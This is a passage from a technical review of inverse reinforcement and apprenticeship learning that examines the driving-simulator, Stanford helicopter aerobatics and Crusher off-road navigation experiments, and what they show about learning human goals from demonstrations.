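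Of the 15 features, five recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded the distance, in whole car lengths, to the nearest car in the same lane. A distance of zero meant a collision. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, giving 1,200 samples per style at ten readings a second. The program then ran 30 rounds of the loop on a simplified version of the simulator, and a person chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

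The table shows the proportion of time each driver spent in collision and the collision weight in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

| Style demonstrated | Demonstrator | Program | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions first, then prefer lanes further right | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: keep right, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
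| Right lane nasty: use the right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the program was "qualitatively able to mimic" all five styles. No true reward existed to score it against, so their evidence of success was a person's judgement, the published videos and the similarity of the feature expectations. The theorem adds little to this evidence, because each style had one demonstration rather than thousands and a person made the final selection.

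The program also matched the demonstrator more closely in some respects than in others. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right lane, while the program spent 32% in the middle and 58% on the right. The program hit cars slightly more than the demonstrator did, so it arguably performed the style better, but someone who used it to predict the demonstrator's lane would often have been wrong.

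The weights are the closest thing in the paper to evidence of reward recovery, because they can be compared with a written description of each driving style. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but that they "generally make intuitive sense". The signs agree with the descriptions, and the collision weight is negative for the nice drivers, positive for the nasty ones, and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. The sizes are less convincing, because the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the weights for the two lanes are almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. This may mean little, since the paper prints only six of the fifteen weights and the others could affect the choice of lane.

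### Learning from a bad driver

The program learned to hit cars by the same procedure it used to learn to avoid them, and about as well. Nothing in the algorithm favours good driving, so whatever is good in the result has to come from the demonstrator. According to Christiano, the method "directly imitates the expert's behavior", will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that its features can measure. He still thinks imitation could help with AI safety, because human demonstrators could use AI systems to demonstrate more than they could do unaided.

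The nasty demonstration also shows that the goal of a performance can differ from the performer's values. The researcher who spent two minutes ramming cars presumably had no wish to ram cars and was testing the algorithm. A perfect inference from those two minutes would have recovered the goal of the performance but still been badly wrong about the researcher's values. None of the 15 features described the researcher's real purpose, which lay outside the simulator.

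Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that the 2004 guarantee ensures the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert, but "also almost as badly". The exception is the version in which a person picks the policy and may choose one that beats the expert. Their alternative treats learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The engineers must first state which features are good and which are bad, and the opponent's weights must match. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the expert's and may be much better. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

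They compared the two methods in a similar driving simulator. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, which produced 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures from the road per second. The 2004 projection method matched both rates exactly, while the new method drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

In a third test, the new method had no expert to learn from and relied only on what the engineers had said about the features. It again drove at medium speed without collisions or departures. The better behaviour therefore came from the engineers' information, and the bad expert's demonstrations contributed nothing on the reported measures. An expert who drove fast and was indifferent to collisions did influence the program, which also drove fast and had 0.5 collisions per second, compared with the expert's 1.1.

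Syed and Schapire recommend that engineers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad include it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. But they show that doing this for every feature removes the program's advantage over the expert, and the program goes back to mimicking the expert.

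## Helicopter aerobatics

Between 2006 and 2008, a group at Stanford University got model helicopters to fly flips, rolls, loops and eventually whole airshows under computer control. Safety researchers meant this work when they cited a physical success of IRL. The group built two systems. In the first, engineers specified the helicopter's path and set the reward weights by hand, using a pilot's flights as a guide. In the second, a program inferred the path from several imperfect flights, and the engineers chose a penalty for straying from it. Both systems flew some manoeuvres at least as well as an expert, but neither took its reward weights directly from an IRL algorithm.

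The helicopters were hobby machines about 1.4 metres long. Two of the pilot's four controls tilt the craft, one turns it about its vertical axis, and one changes the thrust of the main rotor. During autonomous flights, onboard sensors sent measurements to a computer on the ground, which sent back commands ten times a second in the first system and twenty in the second.

*Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* (2009), an overview of the Stanford project, describes using a pilot's demonstrations to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls, what path a manoeuvre should follow, and which errors matter most. The group called all three uses "apprenticeship learning", so a program described by that name did not necessarily infer a reward.

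### The 24 features of the first system

The first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls appeared in 2006, along with two versions of a circling manoeuvre called the funnel. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues began with a model of how the helicopter moves. For the flips and rolls, they fitted it to five minutes of flight data in which the pilot moved each control back and forth. He kept the helicopter upright because the sensors were much less accurate upside down. The model still worked for inverted flight because the forces on a helicopter other than gravity, measured relative to its body, do not depend on which way up it is.

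The reward had 24 features, which were the squares of the helicopter's errors in position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn, of errors accumulated over time, and of the control inputs and their changes from one moment to the next. Every error was a departure from a target path that the engineers had specified by hand. The path therefore defined a flip, and the weights determined only how to trade one kind of error against another.

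A helicopter on its side cannot hold its height, because its rotor pushes only along the rotor's own axis, so it cannot fly a path that requires it to rotate exactly on the spot. Suppose it can either drop 2 metres while rotating on schedule, or drop 1 metre and fall 10 degrees behind. If the penalty is the square of the drop in metres plus 0.02 times the square of the lag in degrees, the first option has a penalty of 4 and the second has a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3, so the controller lets the rotation lag. If the weight on the lag is 0.05 instead, the second option has a penalty of 6, so the controller takes the 2-metre drop.

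### Weights that were unsafe to fly

To find the right trade-off, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 apprenticeship algorithm on it. They report that the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that each round's weights are chosen to correct the learner's current mistakes and may neglect something it will get wrong next. A simulated car can crash in one round and improve in the next, but a crash could destroy a real helicopter.

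They therefore adjusted the weights by hand. They found the features on which the controller's flight differed most from the pilot's, raised or lowered the weights of those features, and tried again, following the algorithm's "philosophy, but not the strict formulation". A few rounds were enough. The pilot's flight still guided the process, but people decided which weights to change and by how much.

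For the flip, the pilot influenced the reward even less. The researchers spent about an hour choosing the cost weights by hand, until the controller could flip indefinitely in their simulator. The controller oscillated on the real helicopter, but the pilot's own flips did not, so the researchers increased the penalty for changing the controls quickly, which produced the final controller. They reused the same weights for the roll.

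Much of the remaining work was control engineering. The first controllers switched rapidly between high and low inputs, and the researchers fixed this by penalising changes in the inputs. But flips and rolls need some fast changes, so they had the computer plan the inputs in advance and penalised only unplanned changes. They also added a penalty on accumulated orientation error. Without the heading part of this penalty, the helicopter pointed 20 to 40 degrees off course in the funnels, and the controllers often failed entirely.

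The funnel produced the clearest measurements. In the tail-in version, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its tail towards the centre, leaning so that the rotor holds it up and pulls it inwards. The reported flight lasted 80 seconds at 5.3 metres per second around a circle with a 5-metre radius, which requires a lean of about 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits, the root-mean-square position error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 1.5 metres, and the heading error was 15 degrees. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep this up for only one or two circuits.

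The flips were less impressive. They were reliable, but the group later described them as "novice-level".

### Inferring the path that the pilot intended

Specifying paths by hand did not work for every manoeuvre. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Its pitch, thrust and movement affect one another in such complicated ways that the researchers repeatedly failed to write down a path it could fly.

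A demonstration gives the program a path that the helicopter can fly. But Coates, Abbeel and Ng point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations* (2007) that a program copying a single flight can at best repeat it, mistakes included. They reasoned that an expert's mistakes usually differ from flight to flight, so several flights together may show the one the pilot intended. Stanford's project page dates flips from a single demonstration to June 2007, and flips and tic-tocs from several demonstrations to September 2007.

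*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) describes the algorithm, and *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) gives a fuller account. The pilot flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow. Typically about five were reasonably good, and the researchers gave only those to the program.

The program could not simply average the flights moment by moment. If one tic-toc has swung fully forwards at the instant when another has swung fully back, their average is a helicopter that does not swing at all. An average path may also break the laws of motion. Coates and colleagues instead treated the intended path as hidden, and each demonstration as an imperfect recording of it at an uneven speed:

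z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + δ(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the helicopter's state and controls at step t of the intended path, and f is a crude model of how the helicopter moves. The term β(t) corrects for errors in that model. In the second line, y(j) is what the sensors recorded at moment j of a demonstration, and τ(j) is the step of the intended path the pilot had reached by then. The term δ(j) accounts for slow drift, because even an expert has trouble keeping a helicopter centred on one spot during aerobatics. The hidden intended path has twice as many steps as the average demonstration. From one recorded moment to the next, the pilot may advance one, two or three steps along it, and more steps mean faster flight.

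Neither the path nor the alignment is known at the start, but each is easier to estimate once the other is fixed. The program therefore alternates between them:

1. It begins with a rough alignment that stretches every demonstration evenly over the hidden path, and with default noise levels.
2. With the alignment fixed, it estimates the path using a Kalman smoother, a standard method for combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements from before and after each moment.
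3. It updates the noise levels according to how far the recordings and the model depart from this path.
4. With the path fixed, it realigns each demonstration using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that matches recordings made at different speeds.
5. It updates the probabilities of advancing one, two or three steps, and returns to step 2 until the estimates settle.

The smoother weighs each piece of information by its reliability. Suppose the model predicts a height of 10 metres with an error variance of 1, while a demonstration recorded 13 metres with an error variance of 2. The model's prediction is twice as reliable and gets twice the weight, so the estimate is 11 metres.

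Steps 2 and 3 are an instance of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the settings that describe them. The realignment in step 4 is an approximation and is not guaranteed to improve the overall fit, but the researchers found that it worked very well.

### How much of the intention came from the flights

The best evidence that the program found something like the pilot's intention comes from two loops in the first airshow. The loops it inferred were rounder and more consistent than the ones he flew, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

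The researchers also gave the algorithm advice about the maneuvers. Flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place. Certain loops and turns should lie in a single vertical plane, and the "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal plane. They entered this advice as extra measurements of the hidden path, with some noise because a helicopter can't flip perfectly on the spot. Abbeel and colleagues compare the advice to what an instructor tells a novice.

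Advice of this kind compensates for a limitation in the model. Random errors that differ from flight to flight tend to cancel, and the drift term absorbs slow changes in position. But if the pilot made the same mistake in every demonstration, the program could not distinguish it from something he meant to do. Coates and colleagues present the removal of known expert flaws as a benefit of the method, and it is, but someone has to know about a flaw before they can add advice against it.

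### Learning how the helicopter responds

The aligned demonstrations had a second use. During violent manoeuvres, the crude model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity. Part of the problem was the air the helicopter had stirred up, which affects its motion but is hard to measure or model.

The researchers avoided modelling the airflow by fitting a separate model to each point on the path. If the helicopter always flies the same sequence, the airflow at a given point is likely to be similar each time, so the position in the sequence partly stands in for it. In fitting the model for time t, they gave data from time t′ the weight

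W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

with σ usually between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from one second away count for 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away for about 2%. This only works once the alignment has established which moments of different flights correspond.

After the helicopter had flown a manoeuvre by itself, the researchers could add that flight to the data and refit the models. In the first airshow, this reduced the root-mean-square position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The published procedure keeps the inferred path and the penalty fixed at this stage, so the whole improvement came from better knowledge of the helicopter, with no new information about what the pilot wanted.

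### The penalty for leaving the path

The controller still needed a reward function. Coates and colleagues chose one that penalised departures from the inferred path in the helicopter's state, in the controls, and in the changes to those controls. They did not infer from the pilot's behaviour how much he minded each kind of error.

Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, and suggest that this was because the inferred path was very close to one that the helicopter could fly. If the helicopter can follow a path exactly, every error can be zero at once, so perfect tracking is optimal whatever positive weights the engineers choose. The weights then matter only for recovering from gusts and other disturbances. The helicopter often could not follow hand-specified paths exactly, so the weights also determined which errors the controller accepted, such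 as changes in height during a flip.

A successful flight is weak evidence for any one set of weights, because many sets produced good flying. The same was true of good driving in the simulator.

The controller followed the path using a method based on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard technique for keeping a system close to a target when its motion is roughly linear and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square. Before the flight, the computer planned how to fly the whole path and estimated the future penalty from any given state along it. Twenty times a second during the flight, it replanned the next two seconds from the helicopter's actual position and used the earlier estimate for everything after that.

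The researchers would have preferred the controller to replan five seconds ahead, but the computer was too slow, so they used two. In simulation, two seconds were usually enough to bring the helicopter about 80% of the way back to its path. On a calm day, they flew the second airshow with replanning two seconds ahead, one second ahead, and not at all. All three versions completed it, but as the replanning horizon shortened, the helicopter strayed further from its path or needed more control effort. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, the helicopter completed manoeuvres with replanning that were impossible without it.

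### What the second system achieved

With the inferred path, the helicopter completed the tic-toc on the first attempt. In repeated rolls, it used less thrust than with the 2006 system, and the spread of its position fell from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3. In the first airshow, it performed eleven kinds of manoeuvre or pose in rapid succession, including loops, flips, tic-tocs and an inverted hover.

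The comparison with the pilot is less precise. Plots of the flights show that the computer usually kept closer to the target path than he did, but the target was the program's own estimate of a good flight, so closeness to it doesn't independently measure quality. The pilot also agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. He was unusually well placed to judge, because the program was designed to infer his intentions, but he also belonged to the project and had helped build the helicopters. The researchers described the system as nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, which is a more modest claim than those they made about accuracy.

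The group also had the helicopter land without engine power, a manoeuvre called autorotation. As the helicopter descends, air turns the rotor, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the descent just before touching down. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage.

This time the researchers slowed down the pilot's best demonstration by hand, so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed, instead of using the program to infer his intended path. The pilot likes to arrive fast, because he can judge his height accurately and convert speed into rotor energy at exactly the right moment. The computer was worse at measuring height and better at measuring rotor speed, so a slower approach was safer for it. The researchers could adapt the path because they knew the pilot wanted a soft landing. A program given only his path could not have made that decision.

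### Chaos from demonstrations of flips

Chaos is among the most difficult manoeuvres for human pilots. The helicopter flips repeatedly on the spot while spinning about its vertical axis, usually at more than 300 degrees per second. The Stanford helicopter first flew chaos in November 2007, although the pilot's demonstrations for this manoeuvre had included only ordinary flips.

The existing controller could not handle such fast spinning, so the researchers designed a new one. It controls the tilt of the disc swept out by the rotor and ignores where the nose points. The researchers took the learned flip, removed any spin from it, and set a separate spin target of 320 degrees per second. At that rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between commands, and the direction in which the controls act turns with it. The controller compensates by basing each command on the helicopter's orientation halfway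 through that turn, 8 degrees ahead.

The helicopter did more than copy, since it flew a manoeuvre, called chaos, that nobody had shown it. But the demonstrations supplied only the flip. The researchers decided that chaos was a flip plus a fast spin, chose the speed of the spin, and built a controller that could combine the two. The program did not infer from the flips what a pilot would want chaos to look like.

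### Where the success came from

| Part of the system | 2006 | 2008 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Target path | Specified by engineers | Inferred from about five good flights and some advice |
| Reward weights | Set by hand, with a pilot's flight as a guide | Chosen by engineers, with many choices working |
| Model of the helicopter | One model for the whole manoeuvre | Separate models along the path, refined after test flights |
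| Controller | Planned before the flight | Replanned twenty times a second |

No published experiment replaces just one part of the first system with its counterpart from the second. The comparison of rolls, for example, replaced both the hand-specified path and the single model, so it can't show how much each contributed. The improvement in the first airshow from 3.29 to 1.75 metres came from better models alone, and the chaos manoeuvre required a new controller. The inferred path probably mattered most for the tic-toc, since the researchers blamed their earlier failures on the difficulty of specifying a path by hand.

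The pilot's demonstrations helped the program learn both the path and the models of the helicopter. The models describe the helicopter's physics rather than the pilot's wishes, even though he produced the data.

Press coverage tended to merge these contributions. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* reported that the helicopter learned by observing an expert "rather than using software to control flight", although the control software ran throughout and queried its model of the helicopter about 52,000 times a second.

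### Whether the 2016 citation was accurate

In their 2016 research agenda, Taylor and colleagues cite the 2010 helicopter paper as a successful application of IRL that reached human-level performance. The performance claim is fair, and understates the results for several manoeuvres. The claim that the system used IRL is much harder to defend. Taylor and colleagues describe IRL, when used for apprenticeship learning, as imitating a person by learning the reward function that the person is approximately optimising. The 2010 system did not do this. In the 2010 paper, Abbeel and colleagues discuss IRL under related work, as a method that extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory" from demonstrations.

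The citation is partly justified, because the helicopter did learn a goal from behaviour in a broad sense. Abbeel and colleagues describe strong connections between their method and IRL, and they title the section of their paper on inferring the path "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". That title is reasonable, because a path together with a penalty for leaving it is a reward function, and the program inferred the path, which the engineers could not write down.

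Taylor and colleagues combined the method of the 2006 paper with the performance of another. In the 2006 work, researchers did run an IRL algorithm on a pilot's flight, but they replaced the algorithm's weights with their own, and their flips fell short of expert standard. It would have been more accurate to write that a program used a pilot's several flawed attempts to infer the path the pilot was trying to fly, and that a controller then followed that path better than the pilot had.

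The later helicopter work is relevant to value learning because it shows one way around Paul Christiano's objection that the 2004 algorithm could never outperform its expert. If a person's attempts fail in different ways, a program can infer an aim that none of the attempts achieved, and a machine with steadier control can achieve it. The aim is still the person's own, and in this case the pilot could watch the result and say whether it was what he had been trying to do.

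### Which claims the flights support

The results support the claim that the systems matched expert pilots. The earlier system flew funnels with more accuracy than expert pilots can sustain, and the pilot who demonstrated manoeuvres for the later system said it flew them at least as well as he did.

The helicopter experiments do not test prediction. The researchers could have held back one good demonstration and checked how closely the inferred path matched it, but they report no such test. That test would have been odd for their purposes, because they wanted a path better than the pilot's next flight.

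The results do not support the claim that the method recovered the pilot's reward function. His approval suggests that the inferred path was close to what he intended, a kind of evidence about his aims that the driving simulator did not provide. But it does not show why he wanted that path or how he would weigh one error against another. The difference between path and goal mattered in the autorotation landings, where he wanted to land softly and the right way to do so depended on who was flying.

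The evidence for transfer is limited. The learned flip remained useful when the researchers added a fast spin, and the controller could bring the helicopter back after wind had blown it off course. But the reward is only for staying near a path, so it gives no guidance when the path is wrong. If a tree stood in the way, the helicopter would be penalised for steering around it. For missions that nobody had demonstrated, Abbeel and colleagues proposed building a library of learned manoeuvres and having a separate planner put them in order. The planner would need its own goal, which their method does not infer.

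## Rough-terrain navigation

The Stanford helicopter followed paths that engineers or a pilot had supplied. An off-road vehicle has to find its own way across unfamiliar ground, so a recording of one good drive is of little use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used demonstrations to learn how strongly to avoid each kind of ground, and left the choice of route to a planner. Their main test vehicle was Crusher, a six-wheeled robot developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes its task as travelling safely and as quickly as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart.

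### Setting the costs by hand

Crusher's perception software turned camera images and laser measurements into features of each small patch of ground, such as the height of the tallest object on it. A cost function converted each patch's features into a single number, and the planner searched for the route with the lowest total.

Early outdoor robots classified terrain only as passable or impassable. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain why this fails on rough ground, where a vehicle can cross many slopes, ditches and bushes but is better off avoiding some of them. The robot Crusher, for example, had to decide how far to push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

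Engineers usually wrote a cost function, watched the robot drive, and adjusted the function when they disliked what they saw. Silver and colleagues call this one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics. In more than three years of work on Crusher's onboard cost function, engineers recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, which the paper estimates took hundreds of hours. Changing the perception software could mean tuning the costs again.

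### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) automated the tuning. The program plans a route with its current costs and compares it with the route a person chose between the same two points. It then raises the cost of features more common on its own route, lowers the cost of those more common on the person's, and plans again.

In the simplest version, the cost of a patch is a weighted sum of its features. If F(P) lists the total of each feature along a route P, the route costs w · F(P). For one demonstration, the program looks for the weights w that minimise

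½λ‖w‖² + [w · F(human) − min over P of (w · F(P) − L(P))]

The term L(P) measures how far a route departs from the human's. In its simplest form, it counts the patches on P that the human did not cross. Subtracting it favors wrong routes during training, so the human's route has to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between them. The bracket is zero once the human's route beats every alternative by that margin.

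The discount also rules out the degenerate answer that troubled Ng and Russell. If every patch cost nothing, all routes would tie, and the human's route would not win by any margin. The first term penalises large weights, because otherwise the program could create any margin it liked by multiplying all the costs by a large number. The parameter λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each update is a small step of size α:

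w ← w − α[F(human) − F(planner) + λw]

Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses 5 patches of grass and 4 of bushes. A person drives over the same 5 patches of grass but goes around the bushes, which adds 5 more patches of grass. The direct route gets a discount of 4, one for each patch the person avoided. Both kinds of ground start with a cost of 2, the step size is 0.1, and λ is 0 for simplicity. The feature totals (grass, bushes) are (10, 0) for the person and (5, 4) for the direct route, so each update subtracts 0.1 × (5, −4) from the weights.

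| | Grass | Bushes | Human's route | Direct route | Direct route with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| After one update | 1.5 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| After two updates | 1.0 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 12.2 |

After one update, the human's route has a lower total penalty than the alternative, but not by the required margin. After the second update, the gap exceeds that margin and the updates stop.

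The program now assigns bushes 2.8 times the cost of grass, but any ratio above 1.25 would make the person's detour worthwhile. The figure of 2.8 depends on the starting costs, the step size and the margin. More demonstrations, with thickets of different sizes, would narrow the range of possible ratios.

Ratliff and colleagues also tried copying the person's actions directly. They trained a classifier to predict which neighbouring patch the person would move to next, and it was right 70 to 85% of the time. Its routes were still poor, which is unsurprising because, if mistakes were independent, a classifier that was right 85% of the time would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4% of the time.

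### LEARCH

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. For instance, bushes might matter little on flat ground but a great deal on a slope. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) presented an early non-linear version. The researchers later replaced it with a simpler and faster method called LEARCH, short for "learning to search", which *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell) describes in full.

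LEARCH keeps the loop but changes the update. It labels the ground on the planner's route +1 and the ground on the human's route −1. It then fits a function R to these labels, using a standard regression method such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and multiplies the old cost by an exponential:

new cost = old cost × exp(ηR)

With a step size η of 0.2, the update raises the cost of ground where R is +1 by about 22% and lowers the cost of ground where R is −1 by about 18%. Because R has a value for every combination of features, the update also changes the cost of ground that neither route crossed. The labels cancel for any kind of ground that the two routes cross equally often.

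The exponential keeps every cost above zero, which many planners require, and lets costs vary widely. If two kinds of ground start with equal costs and LEARCH pushes those costs in opposite directions for ten rounds, one ends up about 55 times the other. In one test with very simple image features, the best weighted sum gave such a narrow range of costs that the planner took the shortest route. LEARCH, using the same features, reproduced the expert's behaviour on new ground after six rounds.

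### Following roads or hiding in trees

An experiment in the 2006 paper shows what this kind of program learns. Ratliff and colleagues sorted the colours of a satellite image into five classes and gave the program a single demonstration that followed a road. On a part of the map it had not trained on, the planner followed roads. They then started again with a single demonstration that kept to the trees, and the planner stayed among the trees instead. *Learning to Search* repeats the experiment with three sets of drawn paths on one map, which produced one cost map for short routes, one for roads and one for staying near trees.

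The ground and its features stayed the same, and only the purpose of the journey differed. The purpose was not a feature, so each cost function describes a trade-off for one mission. It is a poor guide to the person's own values, as were the weights learned from the researcher who rammed cars in the simulator. A vehicle that learned to favour woodland from the hidden route would be badly suited to carrying a patient to hospital.

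Engineers can see this as a strength, because they can change the vehicle's behaviour by drawing a few new lines. But someone has to know that the mission has changed and draw them. A program given all three sets of paths at once would try to fit a single cost function to them, and the result would probably be a compromise that suited none of the missions.

### The demonstrations for Crusher

Before a drive, Crusher received a map made from overhead data, such as satellite images and laser scans from aircraft. During the drive, it used its cameras and laser range finders to compute detailed costs for the ground within 20 metres and coarser ones out to 60. It merged the overhead and onboard data into one cost map and kept replanning its route as new data arrived.

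For the overhead map, an expert drew good routes on an image of the site. The planner's routes came closer to paths held back for testing as the number of training paths rose to about 40. For the onboard costs, three operators drove Crusher by remote control between waypoints over several months, but the final training set covered only about 3 kilometres and took a few hours of human time.

*Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) introduced the change to the algorithm that the onboard case needed. The robot sees only nearby ground, and its view changes as it moves, so the program treats each moment of a drive as a separate planning problem, using the data available at the time. The 3 kilometres supplied hundreds of thousands of examples of ground to cross and millions of examples of ground to avoid, according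 to the 2010 paper. But successive moments overlap heavily, so these examples are far from independent.

The operators did not drive perfectly, and Silver and colleagues made three repairs.

The first deals with routes that no cost function could reproduce. A driver may steer farther around a tree than necessary, across uniform grass. The planner will always choose a tighter route, because a shorter path over identical ground has a lower total cost, whatever cost is assigned to grass. The ordinary update responds by repeatedly lowering the cost of grass, which spoils what the program has learned from other drives. The researchers stopped this drift by rescaling the labels so that the increases and decreases carried equal total weight.

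The second fix treats a demonstration as a corridor instead of an exact line. The program finds the lowest-cost route within a short distance of the person's path and learns from that route. In one example, two drawn paths passed slightly too close to some trees, so the program learned too low a cost for trees. Using a corridor tripled that cost. A corridor that was too wide lost real information, so the researchers chose the width using paths held back from training.

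The third repair discards some moments from the recording. Suppose an operator drives towards a gap, finds a dead end, and turns round. The recording makes it look as if she had meant to drive in and out. The program first learns from each drive separately, finds the moments that fit the rest of the drive unusually badly, and removes them. In one test, removing about 10% of the moments improved the fit to the rest of the drive and, slightly, to other drives.

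All three repairs involve judging the human by what the robot can represent. If an operator swerved to avoid soft sand that the sensors could not detect, the swerve would look like a mistake and the program might discard it. Silver and colleagues recognise this problem, but reply that the robot could not have learned from such a moment anyway. They suggest that an engineer look through the discarded moments for signs that the robot needs a new capability.

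### Learned and hand-tuned costs in the field

*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reports more than 300 kilometres of autonomous travel with the learned overhead maps. By the 2010 paper, the total was more than 600 kilometres in sponsor-monitored trials, plus hundreds more in other tests.

The distance driven shows only that the system was usable. To test whether learning improved it, the researchers ran Crusher over two courses at different sites, changing only the overhead map between runs.

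| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Across the stretches between waypoints, the improvement in average cost was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the improvement in speed only at the 10% level. The costs in the table come from Crusher's onboard cost function, which engineers had tuned by hand. This function was a reasonable measure because Crusher had long driven safely with it, but it reflected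 the engineers' own idea of good ground.

Learning the maps also saved time. Preparing an overhead map for a test site by hand took one or two days, while drawing example paths took one or two hours. In a timed comparison on a site of 2 square kilometres, an expert spent 60 minutes classifying the terrain and tuning the costs to build the map by hand, and 12 minutes drawing paths for the learned map. These figures exclude the work of turning raw images into features, which both methods needed.

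The onboard costs faced a harder test because the hand-tuned version was already very good. Silver and colleagues compared that version with three learned ones over more than 150 kilometres, with 295 trials for each. The last column below converts each version's average rate of emergency stops for safety into an approximate count.

| Onboard cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Safety stops per trial | Safety stops in all |
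|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.027 | 8 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.054 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.034 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted examples | 3.39 | 0.030 | 9 |

The best learned version, in the last row, was significantly faster than the hand-tuned one, backed up less and used less motor current. Its rate of safety stops was not significantly different, but with only 8 and 9 stops to compare, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The result is still impressive given that it took a few hours of driving, compared with hundreds of hours of hand-tuning.

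The second row shows most clearly what the program had learned. Crusher had a global planner, which found a route all the way to the goal but ignored the limits on how the vehicle could turn, and a local planner, which chose the next short movement from those the vehicle could make. A small extra cost was enough to make the global planner go around an obstacle. The local planner had fewer movements to choose from, so it needed a higher cost before it would swerve. Costs learned with the global planner were therefore too low for the local planner, and the rate of safety stops doubled.

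For the version in the last row, the researchers first replaced each piece of human driving with the closest match the local planner could produce. The learned costs therefore reflected the operators' preferences but also compensated for that planner's limits.

### From better routes to human preferences

The field results only indirectly support the claim that Crusher matched its demonstrators. The trials compared it with a hand-tuned Crusher, and nobody reports having the human operators drive the same courses. The trials do show that demonstrations can replace most of the hand-tuning without making the vehicle noticeably worse.

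There is more direct evidence that the learned maps can predict human routes. The researchers compared planned routes with human routes that the program had not seen, scoring them from 0 for an exact match to nearly 1 for a route that stayed far away. On the site of 2 square kilometres, the learned map scored 0.43 and the hand-tuned map 0.56. On a larger site, where a team member who had not worked on the overhead costs drew the test paths, the scores were 0.551 and 0.675. The learned maps were clearly better, but at 0.43 the planner still often left the human's route. Some of those departures may have been over ground that the person would have found just as good.

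The method does not aim to recover a true reward function, and the results do not show that it does. The 2006 paper is explicitly "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". In one simulation, Silver and colleagues generated the example routes from known costs. But they scored the learned costs by how well they reproduced other routes, which different costs might have done equally well. The doubled safety stops are stronger evidence that the learned costs are not the operators' own, because how much a person minds driving through bushes does not depend on which planner the robot uses.

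Transfer to new terrain worked when the terrain had familiar features and the mission stayed the same. Even then, researchers using overhead maps usually drew new paths for each test site. Transfer to a new mission failed by design, as the experiment with roads and trees shows.

### Legged robots and later off-road work

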